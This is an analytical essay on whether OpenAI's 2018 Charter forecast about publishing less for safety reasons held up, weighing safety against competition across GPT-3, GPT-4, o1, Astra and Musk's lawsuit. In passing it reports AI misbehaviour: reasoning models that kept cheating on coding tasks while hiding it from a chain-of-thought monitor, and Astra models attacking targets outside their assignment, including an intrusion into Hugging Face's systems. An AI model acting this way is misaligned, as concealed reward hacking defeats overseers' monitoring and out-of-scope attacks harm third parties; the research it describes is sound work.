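The Charter also predicted that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. Two surveys have counted such research from AI companies, but neither can show whether OpenAI shares more of it.

The earlier survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for papers by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024, fewer than three a month across the three companies, and sorted them into nine approaches. Their narrow definition excluded policy research and work on everyday harms such as bias, and the period is too short to show a change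 since 2018.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider set of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies, including OpenAI, and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them, or about 12 percent, as dealing with safety and reliability. The journal *IEEE Access* published a peer-reviewed version in 2026.

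Strauss and colleagues' main finding is that companies' safety research concentrated increasingly on aligning and testing models before release. Fewer than one in twenty corporate papers examined what happens once people and businesses are using an AI system, according to the AI Disclosures Project's (2025) summary of the paper. Research on alignment and testing matters, but outsiders can do some of it too. Companies are better placed to study how models are used because they have records of what people do with them, yet they published little on that subject.

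The survey's 12 percent figure combines all eleven institutions over five years, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's own output rose. Because the survey covers only published papers, it misses studies that a company finished but never released. It also gives a brief technical note the same weight as a method that changes how every laboratory works. The total would look healthy even if a company were publishing only its reassuring results.

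### System cards, threat reports and shared tests

Much of what OpenAI now shares about safety takes forms that hardly existed in 2018. In its update for the Paris summit, OpenAI listed the six system cards it had published since making its voluntary commitments in 2023. They covered image and video generators, GPT-4o, o1, and Operator, a program that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. In a typical card, OpenAI explains which dangerous abilities its staff tested for, what they found, how outside experts tried to make the model misbehave, and what the company changed as a result.

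Before 2018 no AI laboratory routinely published anything like these cards, which contain more about risk than the original GPT-2 paper did. But they are closer to a manufacturer's safety certificate than to a scientific paper. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose the results of their risk tests but give too little detail for others to repeat the tests. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model has learned to behave well or was trained on the questions.

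OpenAI has also decided for itself when to publish a system card. In the Paris update it promised one for deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web sources, "before we expand access". The first customers therefore had the tool before the card existed. In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. That may have been a fair description of the risk, but readers who rely on system cards learn only about the models OpenAI classifies as important.

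Reports on misuse are perhaps the clearest addition. In 2024 OpenAI published four reports on people it had caught abusing its models, including hackers working for governments and a covert Iranian influence operation. It could detect this abuse because it kept the models on its own servers. During the GPT-2 release OpenAI's staff couldn't see what governments were doing, but by 2024 they could see some of it directly. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's choice of cases, though, because only OpenAI has the records.

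Tests by other organizations reduce the need to trust OpenAI. According to the same update, government institutes in the United States and Britain evaluated o1, and the research groups METR and Apollo Research helped OpenAI assess the most serious risks. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Each company thus let a competitor publish failures that it could easily have kept private. The exercise covered only models that customers could already use, so it could not stop a dangerous model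 from being released.

OpenAI also continued to publish conventional safety papers. One of the most useful was Baker and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). The researchers used one model to read the reasoning that another wrote out before answering, and found that this often caught the second model cheating on programming tasks. When they trained that model to avoid reasoning that looked suspicious, it went on cheating in many cases but stopped mentioning it. Any laboratory with a reasoning model can use this finding, and OpenAI published it without revealing how it had trained its own models. This is some evidence against the worry Soares raised at MIRI that safety research and dangerous methods are too entangled to separate.

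The Charter's third category, standards research, has received less attention. In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for deciding whether a model is too risky to release. It also founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, an industry group that has published advice on safety testing. OpenAI joined the committee steering a common standard for labeling the origin of images, and attached those labels to images made by its own generator. These efforts contribute to shared practice, but most are rules and tools, and only some are research with findings that others can examine.

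### Policy and economic research

Miles Brundage complained that OpenAI's prominence and the number of people there who reviewed its publications made it hard for him to publish policy research on all the topics he cared about. He wrote this in a public explanation of why he left in October 2024, after six years in which he had become OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI. He had helped write both *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and the main report on GPT-2's release.

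Brundage thought it reasonable for companies to restrict publishing to some extent, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but he felt the restrictions had become too much. OpenAI responded that it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. He gave no list of blocked papers, so his account can't show how much research the public missed. It is still strong evidence that the restrictions grew, because he had watched the process from inside since 2018, didn't object to secrecy in general, and worked on the kind of research that the Charter had said would become more important to share.

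A similar dispute arose over economic research. In 2023 OpenAI researchers co-wrote a widely cited paper estimating that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers. In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had since become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic harms, such as job losses, and preferred to publish favorable findings. At least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

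OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesperson said that the team's rigorous work helped the public and policymakers understand how people use AI and how it affects the economy, and that the company had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of the research. *Wired* also quoted an internal message from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. He wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was an actor in the world as well as a research institution and should build solutions to the problems it raised.

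Kwon's argument is sensible as a statement of a company's responsibilities, but it is a poor reason for publishing less, because outsiders may be able to solve a problem that OpenAI has only found. The allegation is harder to assess because it rests mainly on unnamed sources and a departing employee, and researchers often disagree with managers about whether a study is ready. In September 2025 OpenAI's economists and academic colleagues had also published a large study of how people use ChatGPT, based on the company's own records, which is the kind of information Strauss and colleagues had found lacking. But the study described usage, and the complaint in *Wired* was about harm, so the study does not disprove that OpenAI was reluctant to publish research on harm.

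OpenAI very likely shares more safety material than it did in 2018, partly because it has grown from a few dozen employees to thousands. It probably also shares more safety research that others can check and build on, given its work on gpt-oss and on monitoring, but this is less certain. There has been modest progress on standards. The two accounts from former staff suggest that OpenAI became more restrictive about policy research as its influence grew, and the company has not fully answered them.

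If the Charter meant only that sharing safety, policy, and standards research would become more important, it was right, partly because OpenAI has become more secretive about its models. If readers could fairly expect OpenAI to make up for publishing less by sharing more of all three, it has done so for safety research, a little for standards research, and probably not for policy research.

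## Safety or competition as the reason for publishing less

OpenAI's 2018 Charter forecast that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and OpenAI did publish less about its leading models after that. But from 2020 it was also selling access to models it no longer released, which gave it a commercial reason to withhold details. A training method can be both dangerous in the wrong hands and valuable to a competitor, so the fall in publishing does not show which concern motivated OpenAI.

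### Pretext, mixed motives and coincidence

Safety was a pretext if OpenAI cited it as a reason but it played no part in the company's decisions to publish less. OpenAI had mixed motives if both safety and competition influenced those decisions. If OpenAI withheld work for safety alone, and the secrecy also helped its business, its safety and commercial interests coincided.

All these explanations predict that OpenAI will withhold work that is both dangerous and valuable, but they differ on work that is only one of the two.

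| Explanation | Valuable but harmless work | Dangerous but commercially worthless work |
|---|---|---|
| Pretext | Withheld | Published |
| Coincidence of interests | Published | Withheld |
| Mixed motives, either one enough | Withheld | Withheld |
| Mixed motives, both needed | Published | Published |

OpenAI's best models have arguably been both dangerous and valuable, so more examples of it withholding them are almost no help in deciding whether its motive was safety or competition. Harmless work that OpenAI kept secret would be more useful, as evidence against the view that its safety concerns merely coincided with its commercial interests. So would dangerous work that it withheld to its own disadvantage, as evidence against the view that safety was a pretext.

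Statements by people at OpenAI are also evidence. Citing safety makes a company look better than citing competition does, so an admission that competition mattered is more credible than a claim that safety did. An organization can also have mixed motives even if each employee has only one, because a safety researcher and a sales manager can approve the same decision for different reasons.

The Charter's forecast was right about the cause if OpenAI's safety and competitive interests coincided, and wrong if safety was a pretext. It is harder to judge if OpenAI's motives were mixed. If it took both safety and competition to make OpenAI publish less, safety was a real cause, but OpenAI left out an equally important one. If competition alone would have been enough, OpenAI would have published less even without safety concerns.

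### The emails of January 2018

Two months before the Charter appeared, two of OpenAI's leaders received a competitive argument against open research from Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla in 2017. On 31 January 2018, Karpathy sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, which showed Google dominating with 83 papers. Within the hour, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on a path of "certain failure relative to Google" and asked Karpathy what he thought.

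In an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Karpathy wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete seriously. He argued that Google could copy a published algorithm almost immediately and run it at a scale OpenAI could not afford. Continuing to do research in the open might therefore make things worse and help Google "for free". Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding the research with car sales. He did not propose that OpenAI stop publishing. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman a few hours later and commented that Karpathy was "exactly right".

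Brockman, who had written to Musk an hour before Karpathy did, saw openness as an advantage. He called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should be perceived as providing a "public good to the research community" and should keep other organizations "honest and open via leading by example". In the same email he said that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. He evidently didn't measure openness by the number of papers, and he cared how OpenAI looked as well as what it shared.

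Parts of Brockman's email closely resemble the Charter. He wrote that OpenAI's fiduciary duty should be to humanity and that it should not join a race to the wire. Both ideas are in the Charter, along with the commitment to public goods. The publishing sentence already had its final wording when Altman sent Musk a draft on 2 April, to which Musk replied, "Sounds fine".

The emails show that Sutskever and Brockman knew of a competitive reason to publish less before OpenAI released the Charter, but not that either of them accepted it. Karpathy no longer worked at OpenAI when he made his point about open research, and the archive contains no reply to it from Sutskever or Brockman. The lack of a reply is weak evidence, since the archive holds only what the lawsuit and OpenAI made public, and the founders also spoke by phone and in person.

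A message of 25 March 2018 is more awkward for OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk who also advised OpenAI, told him that Altman was planning to raise money from four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. She wrote that they seemed willing "just for access reasons". She did not say what they wanted access to, but if it was OpenAI's technology, they would have had less reason to invest in a laboratory that gave everything away. So OpenAI had at least begun to acquire another reason to publish less two weeks before the Charter named safety and security as the reasons. Omitting it was misleading only if OpenAI's leaders already expected it to matter, and the emails do not show whether they did.

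Even in private, OpenAI's founders did not clearly separate competition from safety. In 2016 Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if Google's DeepMind won. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told him they shared his fear that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Someone who believes this will regard keeping an advance from Google as a safety measure, but the belief is also very convenient for a company competing with Google.

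### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 in June 2020 and sold access to the model through an API. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access, but it could not recall a model it had released.

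OpenAI put money first on this list, and it did need money. Fortune (2020) reported that Altman had justified creating a for-profit arm in 2019 by citing the enormous computing bills of large AI projects, and that Microsoft had then invested $1 billion. GPT-3's size is a good reason to offer an API, but not to withhold the weights too. It also slightly weakens the argument from misuse, because a fraudster without a large computer could not have run the model either.

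When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method as well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as the reasons for giving no further details. OpenAI planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more specific that week about which reason mattered more. He told Fortune's AI editor (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*) that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its achievement quickly. He also told The Verge's James Vincent (*OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*) that safety was "not yet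 as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected this to change once the models became powerful enough to make it easy to do a great deal of harm.

These interviews are the best evidence of why OpenAI published less about GPT-4, because Sutskever had a strong incentive to give safety as the main reason and both times gave competition instead. His colleagues may have weighed the reasons differently. But he was the company's most senior scientist and had believed since at least 2016 that OpenAI should eventually stop sharing its science, so it is hard to argue that safety was the main reason in 2023 when even he thought it was competition.

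Vincent also suggested that OpenAI might be hiding its training data to avoid copyright lawsuits, a motive unrelated to competition or safety. Sutskever answered that training data is a form of technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material. Fear of lawsuits could explain the secrecy about the data, but not about the number of parameters, which gives no one grounds to sue.

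When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's written reasoning. OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

OpenAI hoped to monitor a model's reasoning for signs that it was, for example, manipulating the user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train it to keep its reasoning polite or within policy. But uncensored reasoning might contain things that OpenAI did not want users to see, so the company hid it from them. OpenAI said much less in the post about the training method, which it called a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm", and gave no reason for omitting the details.

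OpenAI did not cite the Charter's sentence about publishing in any of these three documents, as it had for GPT-2. The closest it came was in a passage about AI races in the GPT-4 report, which quoted the pledge to stop competing with a careful rival. OpenAI did give a commercial reason in all three. Because it stated that reason in the same sentence as safety, it was not using safety as a pretext in the crudest sense, to hide its commercial motives. But in the Charter, it had given only safety and security concerns as reasons it expected to publish less. OpenAI in effect corrected that forecast in the GPT-4 report, though it did not present this as a correction.

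### The case against OpenAI

The journalist Karen Hao made the most thorough case that competition came first. She spent three days at OpenAI's office for *MIT Technology Review* and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators and others. Her article appeared in February 2020, before OpenAI sold anything. Her main conclusion, reproduced in the forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, was that OpenAI had let "a fierce competitiveness and mounting pressure for ever more funding" erode its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Many of her sources insisted on anonymity because they feared retaliation or lacked permission to speak.

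Hao's most direct evidence about publishing concerned experiments on how much existing methods improve with more data and computing power. She reported that OpenAI kept the results secret for about six months because it saw them as its main competitive advantage, and that it told employees and interns not to reveal them. Misuse does not explain the secrecy, because the results were research findings, not a model that a fraudster could run. Someone worried about a race might still have hidden the results, since every rival could have learned from them that spending more would pay off. OpenAI published them in January 2020, which a company interested only in its lead would have had little reason to do.

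Hao also found that the staff took the Charter very seriously. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) repeats her observations that employees' pay depended partly on how well they followed it and that Brockman recited it "like scripture". The article adds that people can twist such a text to fit a new story, in this case the need to raise revenue. According to the article, Hao described a company obsessed with secrecy and its image but did not dismiss its humanitarian mission.

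In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, Hao went further and compared the leading AI companies to colonial empires. On her account, they take resources that are not theirs, exploit labor, control the production of knowledge, and justify all this by warning that a worse empire will otherwise win. This criticism is stronger than the charge of pretext because it doesn't require anyone to lie. People who sincerely believe they must stay ahead of a dangerous rival will find a safety reason for almost any secret that helps them stay ahead.

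The researchers who objected to the GPT-4 report argued mainly that secrecy makes AI less safe. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people can't judge where a model will fail without knowing what data it was trained on. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have been trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to keep business secrets, but asked how researchers could suggest fixes for a system they could not examine.

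Even people working on security had to guess at GPT-4's design. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticizes the GPT-4 report for lacking almost all the details needed to understand the design, and speculates from indirect clues that the model was a mixture of experts. The education researcher Stephen Downes concluded that when Sutskever said open-sourcing made no sense, he meant "business sense" and not "safety sense".

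If these critics are right, secrecy harms safety, and OpenAI should have taken that harm into account. Sutskever partly agreed, telling Vincent that "we would learn more" if more people studied the models and that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that reason. Access lets researchers find failures, but it doesn't show them the causes. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding the details, but that companies should not make such decisions alone. She wanted independent third parties to scrutinize them.

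### The replies

In a 2022 post about common misconceptions about OpenAI, Jacob Hilton, a researcher there, rejected the claims that its leaders dismissed the risk of human extinction from AI and that they did not understand the danger of a race. He also quoted the Charter's pledge to help a careful rival. If he was right, the leaders could have had sincere safety reasons for secrecy, and safety was not necessarily just a pretext. But the post was not about why OpenAI withheld particular work, and leaders who sincerely worry about extinction can still keep a secret for money. Some readers who shared that worry complained that OpenAI was still publishing too much, because its papers helped others build more powerful systems.

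In a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman wrote that OpenAI's original thinking about openness had been wrong. The company had moved from believing it should release everything to working out how to safely share access to its systems and their benefits. In the same footnote, he explained that OpenAI had changed its corporate structure because a nonprofit could not raise enough money. He did not mention competition as a reason for secrecy, though OpenAI gave it as one in the GPT-4 report less than three weeks later.

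Altman had partly changed his mind by 31 January 2025, seven years after Karpathy's email. In a Reddit Q&A, someone asked whether OpenAI would consider publishing its research. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that Altman favored the idea and thought OpenAI needed a new open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority.

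The timing suggests that competition prompted this concession. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model eleven days earlier, and Altman also admitted that it had reduced OpenAI's lead, according to Fortune (2025). Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, told the magazine that value was shifting from the models to the applications people build with them. An open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want ChatGPT or its API. OpenAI therefore had a business reason to release gpt-oss that August, so the release does not show that safety had been the only obstacle to openness.

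A defender could answer that DeepSeek also weakened the safety argument, because withholding a model prevents less harm once a similar one is free to download. But then Altman could have said that OpenAI's caution had been right and was no longer necessary. Instead he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", which is a strange way to describe a precaution that worked. The remark was informal, though, and he may have been thinking of smaller models that OpenAI could have released all along.

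### Four tests

Stated motives can be incomplete, so it helps to compare them with what OpenAI did. Readers can check whether the withheld item would help someone cause harm, and whether OpenAI refused it to dangerous people or to competitors. They can also check whether OpenAI released the item after others had released an equivalent, and whether the company also accepted limits that lost it money.

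| Model and withheld item | Misuse | Access | Expiry | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: weights | Helpful to abusers | Refused to the public, licensed to Microsoft | Still withheld | Small |
| GPT-4: size, data and method | Helpful mainly to other developers | Refused to nearly everyone | Still withheld | Months of delay |
| o1: raw reasoning | Mostly unhelpful to abusers | Refused to all users | Fuller summaries | Some annoyed customers |
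| GPT-6 Astra: advanced hacking ability | Very helpful to abusers | Refused to most customers | Too early to say | Substantial |

GPT-3's weights pass the misuse test because they would have helped the spammers and propagandists OpenAI worried about in 2019. Keeping the weights private also let OpenAI review every application before launch and ban harassment, spam and radicalization. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) later credited this control with helping it catch government-backed hackers.

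The access test gives less support to the safety explanation. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft was unlikely to use the model for spam, so the license was consistent with caution. But caution does not explain why OpenAI chose its own investor over other large, accountable companies. Academic researchers could only apply for API access, and OpenAI admitted very few of them at first despite tens of thousands of applications.

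GPT-3 also fails the expiry test. In 2022 Meta shared a model of the same size with researchers, and an international group of scientists released another to the public. OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 model soon after others did, but it kept GPT-3's weights private even after giving away the much stronger gpt-oss. By then few people wanted GPT-3, so OpenAI may simply have had no reason to release it. Still, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) observed, OpenAI was by 2020 selling the kind of technology it had once withheld for fear of misuse. This was not hypocrisy, because supervised access is safer than a release. But OpenAI now stood to lose a product if it decided that a model was safe enough to give away.

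The details OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 would have helped other developers rather than fraudsters, so publishing them would have affected safety mainly through the risk of a race between developers. The GPT-4 report describes how OpenAI studied that risk by asking skilled forecasters how different ways of launching the model would affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less would slow the race.

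OpenAI spent six months on safety work and testing before launching GPT-4, partly because of this concern, and the delay must have lost it some revenue. It then began selling the model without waiting another six months. It had also concluded that the model's international effect would come mostly from increased demand for competing products in other countries. Withholding the method and delaying the launch further would both slow competitors, but withholding the method protected OpenAI's sales, while a longer delay would have reduced them. OpenAI chose the less costly measure, as one would expect if commercial interest limited how cautious it was.

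A year later, OpenAI wrote in its comment to the government agency that even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky". It cited a study that had found that GPT-4 posed no significant additional risk of helping someone create a biological threat. In July 2024 Meta released the weights of a model it considered comparable to GPT-4, with a long paper on how it had trained the model. OpenAI still did not publish GPT-4's details. Given this and Sutskever's interviews, OpenAI would very likely have withheld them even if it had thought them harmless. It is impossible to tell whether it would also have withheld them for safety alone, because it never had to choose between safety and competition.

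Later research supports half of OpenAI's safety argument for hiding o1's reasoning. OpenAI said in 2025 that people cannot realistically review 10,000 or more lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer, so reading a model's reasoning may be the best way to catch it cheating. Baker and colleagues found that models trained against suspicious reasoning learn to conceal it, which is a good reason to leave the reasoning uncensored.

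Monitoring the reasoning is not by itself a reason to hide it from users. The best safety argument is that a company whose customers read the raw reasoning would soon feel pressure to clean it up, and would then lose the ability to monitor it. That is plausible, but a warning label might have been enough. The competitive reason is simpler. A rival could collect the reasoning and train its own model to imitate it, which is called distillation. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison was frustrated that customers had to pay for reasoning they could not see. He and other paying developers were no danger to anyone, but either a safety rule or a rule against distillation would have kept them from seeing the reasoning.

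DeepSeek let users read its model's raw reasoning. OpenAI soon began showing fuller summaries, but not the raw text. In the same Reddit session as Altman's concession, Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said that showing everything would lead to competitive distillation. OpenAI later let anyone who runs gpt-oss read its raw reasoning, but advised developers not to show it to their own users. This indicates that OpenAI was more willing to reveal raw reasoning when doing so did not expose its best models. Safety was a real but fairly weak reason for withholding it, and competition was probably a sufficient one.

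The case for a safety motive is much stronger in 2026. On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework (*Path to Astra*). The version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities, which would plainly help an attacker. The British government's AI Security Institute also found evidence of danger when it tested an early version with the cyber safeguards off. According to The Next Web, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model.

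These limits cost OpenAI money, because security companies would pay for the abilities it blocked. It planned to offer those abilities to more customers gradually. In late September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic had released a new model in September. If OpenAI had been using safety only as an excuse, it would have had no reason to hold back a finished product while a competitor was selling a new one.

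The cost test still can't show whether OpenAI acted out of concern for the public or fear of the consequences for itself. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, and by the end of September a US senator and the Federal Trade Commission had both opened inquiries that covered the company. Another incident might have cost OpenAI more than a delayed product. The distinction matters less for the Charter's forecast, because if OpenAI withheld a model for fear of being punished for the harm the model might do, the danger was still the reason for withholding it.

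The limits on Astra also restrict access to a model, whereas the Charter forecast that OpenAI would publish less research. A company can worry about what customers might do with a model and still keep the training method secret because competitors would copy it. The evidence for a safety motive is strongest for Astra's hacking abilities, which OpenAI would never have released as a paper, and weakest for the details missing from the GPT-4 report, which an OpenAI paper would once have included.

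## The sentence in the disputes over OpenAI's mission

In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the open, nonprofit laboratory he had helped found and fund. The lawsuit raised the question of whether OpenAI owed anyone the openness it had once offered. OpenAI had told the public in 2018 to expect less publishing for safety reasons, and it later withheld work for commercial reasons too. Whether publishing less broke a duty depends on what kind of document the Charter is and on what Musk knew and accepted at the time.

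### The Charter's legal standing

OpenAI's Charter is easy to confuse with a certificate of incorporation, which lawyers often call a "corporate charter". Founders create an American corporation by filing this certificate with a state. A nonprofit's certificate also sets out its purposes, and a state attorney general can sue the organization for using its money for something else. OpenAI wrote the Charter more than two years after it incorporated, and simply posted it on its website. AGORA classes the Charter as a document enacted by a private company.

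The December 2015 certificate committed OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek to" requires only an effort, and "when applicable" allows for cases in which OpenAI would open-source nothing. People sometimes leave out "when applicable", which makes the commitment sound firmer than it was. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Musk's case, left it out when she summarized the founders' aims in early 2026, in a decision reproduced as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

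OpenAI's certificate of incorporation made a legal commitment about technology, but it was too vague to settle many cases and gave no reasons for keeping technology closed. The Charter's statement about research was more specific but had no obvious legal force. It mentioned safety and security concerns, but only in predicting that they would reduce OpenAI's publishing.

The Charter gained some legal weight in March 2019, when OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI wrote that the new company's "primary fiduciary obligation is to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter". Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake.

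These agreements mainly protected OpenAI from its own investors. If the company gave up profit for the sake of the Charter, for example by helping a rival close to AGI, an investor could not easily complain. An outside researcher probably could not have used the agreements to demand that OpenAI publish a paper. The obligation was also to the Charter's "aims", which include providing public goods but not the expectation of publishing less, so OpenAI LP could hardly have breached its duty by publishing more or less than the forecast suggested.

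The new company also made the certificate's open-sourcing clause less useful to outsiders. The clause bound the nonprofit, but OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed into the for-profit company, according to testimony quoted in FindLaw's copy of the decision. The nonprofit still controlled OpenAI LP but no longer did the research itself.

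### Musk's claim and OpenAI's answer

Musk first sued OpenAI in California state court in February 2024, then filed a new suit in federal court that August. Fortune (2024) reported that he alleged in the first complaint that OpenAI's close relationship with Microsoft had undermined its original mission of creating open-source technology free from undue corporate influence. His lawyers wrote that OpenAI still professed on its website that its "charter" was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but that it had in reality become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft.

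These critics used "charter" loosely to mean OpenAI's mission, but the mission comes from the Charter's opening sentence. A critic who relies on that sentence also has to address the forecast at the end of the Charter that OpenAI would publish less. The forecast would not excuse everything Musk complained about, since closing a model for Microsoft's benefit is not a safety or security measure.

Musk's central claim in federal court was that his donations had created a charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives property intending that the recipient must use it for a charitable purpose. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, and he alleged that the defendants had turned the organization into "a for-profit, closed source entity". The duty he claimed they had broken therefore included openness as well as limits on profit.

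The difficulty was proving the terms of the gift. In one of the cases Gonzalez Rogers discussed, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, to support basic research. If the university failed to meet the conditions, the money would go to another medical school. The donor sued when the university failed to appoint someone qualified, and the court let the case proceed. With terms that clear, a court can compare what the university did with what it had agreed to do.

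Much of the evidence in Musk's case was in emails. Fortune (2025) reported that, as early as March 2025, the judge had treated the existence of a trust as the question that would decide the whole case. That month she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her finding that the emails were "highly suggestive" but that whether anyone had created a trust "remains a toss-up".

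In March 2024, OpenAI responded to the charge that it had broken a commitment to openness by publishing some of the founders' emails. It argued that Musk had accepted that OpenAI would not build open-source AGI and would not always share its science, according to Fortune, and it cited Sutskever's 2016 message about becoming less open. That message is good evidence against the claim that the founders had promised unconditional openness, but it doesn't address the complaint about Microsoft, because the reason Sutskever gave was the danger of an unscrupulous developer.

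In December 2024, OpenAI published *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), which recounted that in 2017 Musk had demanded majority ownership and control of a proposed for-profit company, and had registered one called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. These facts undermine his claim that he had always insisted on a charity, but they have little to do with openness, because either kind of organization can publish its research or keep it secret.

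Brockman's private notes, disclosed in the lawsuit, reflect badly on OpenAI. In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they became a different kind of company three months later, he added, "then it was a lie". He was writing about OpenAI's legal structure, not its publishing, but the notes are relevant to judging how candid OpenAI was in the spring of 2018 because they show that its leaders had recently told a donor one thing while considering another.

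Two documents from Microsoft address openness more directly. In March 2018, a few weeks before the Charter, Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a new commercial venture in AI hardware and services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He could not imagine that they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". An outsider reading the plans at the time therefore connected commerce with secrecy, a connection OpenAI did not make in the Charter. Scott's interpretation doesn't show what Altman intended to publish.

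The second document is the agreement OpenAI signed in July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in it. The agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive license to commercialize one of OpenAI's models for a year and barred OpenAI from making that model open source during that time. OpenAI accepted this ban for a purely commercial reason, fifteen months after giving safety and security as the reasons it would publish less. The ban was narrow and did not prevent OpenAI from releasing the full GPT-2 that November, but it is the earliest firm evidence that a business partner's interests limited what OpenAI could release. OpenAI agreed to it almost a year before withholding GPT-3.

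### "Sounds fine"

On 2 April 2018, a week before the Charter appeared, Altman emailed the draft to Musk and asked, "any thoughts?" Musk replied 51 minutes later, "Sounds fine". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the full draft, with the publishing sentence at the end. OpenAI was still editing other parts. The draft defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable "creative" work, and OpenAI dropped the word "creative" before publication.

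Musk had left OpenAI's board that February, though on 25 March Shivon Zilis reminded him that he was technically still a member until he sent a one-line resignation. He kept paying the rent for OpenAI's offices until September 2020. Altman was therefore asking a donor and former co-chair for his opinion, and did not need Musk's consent to publish.

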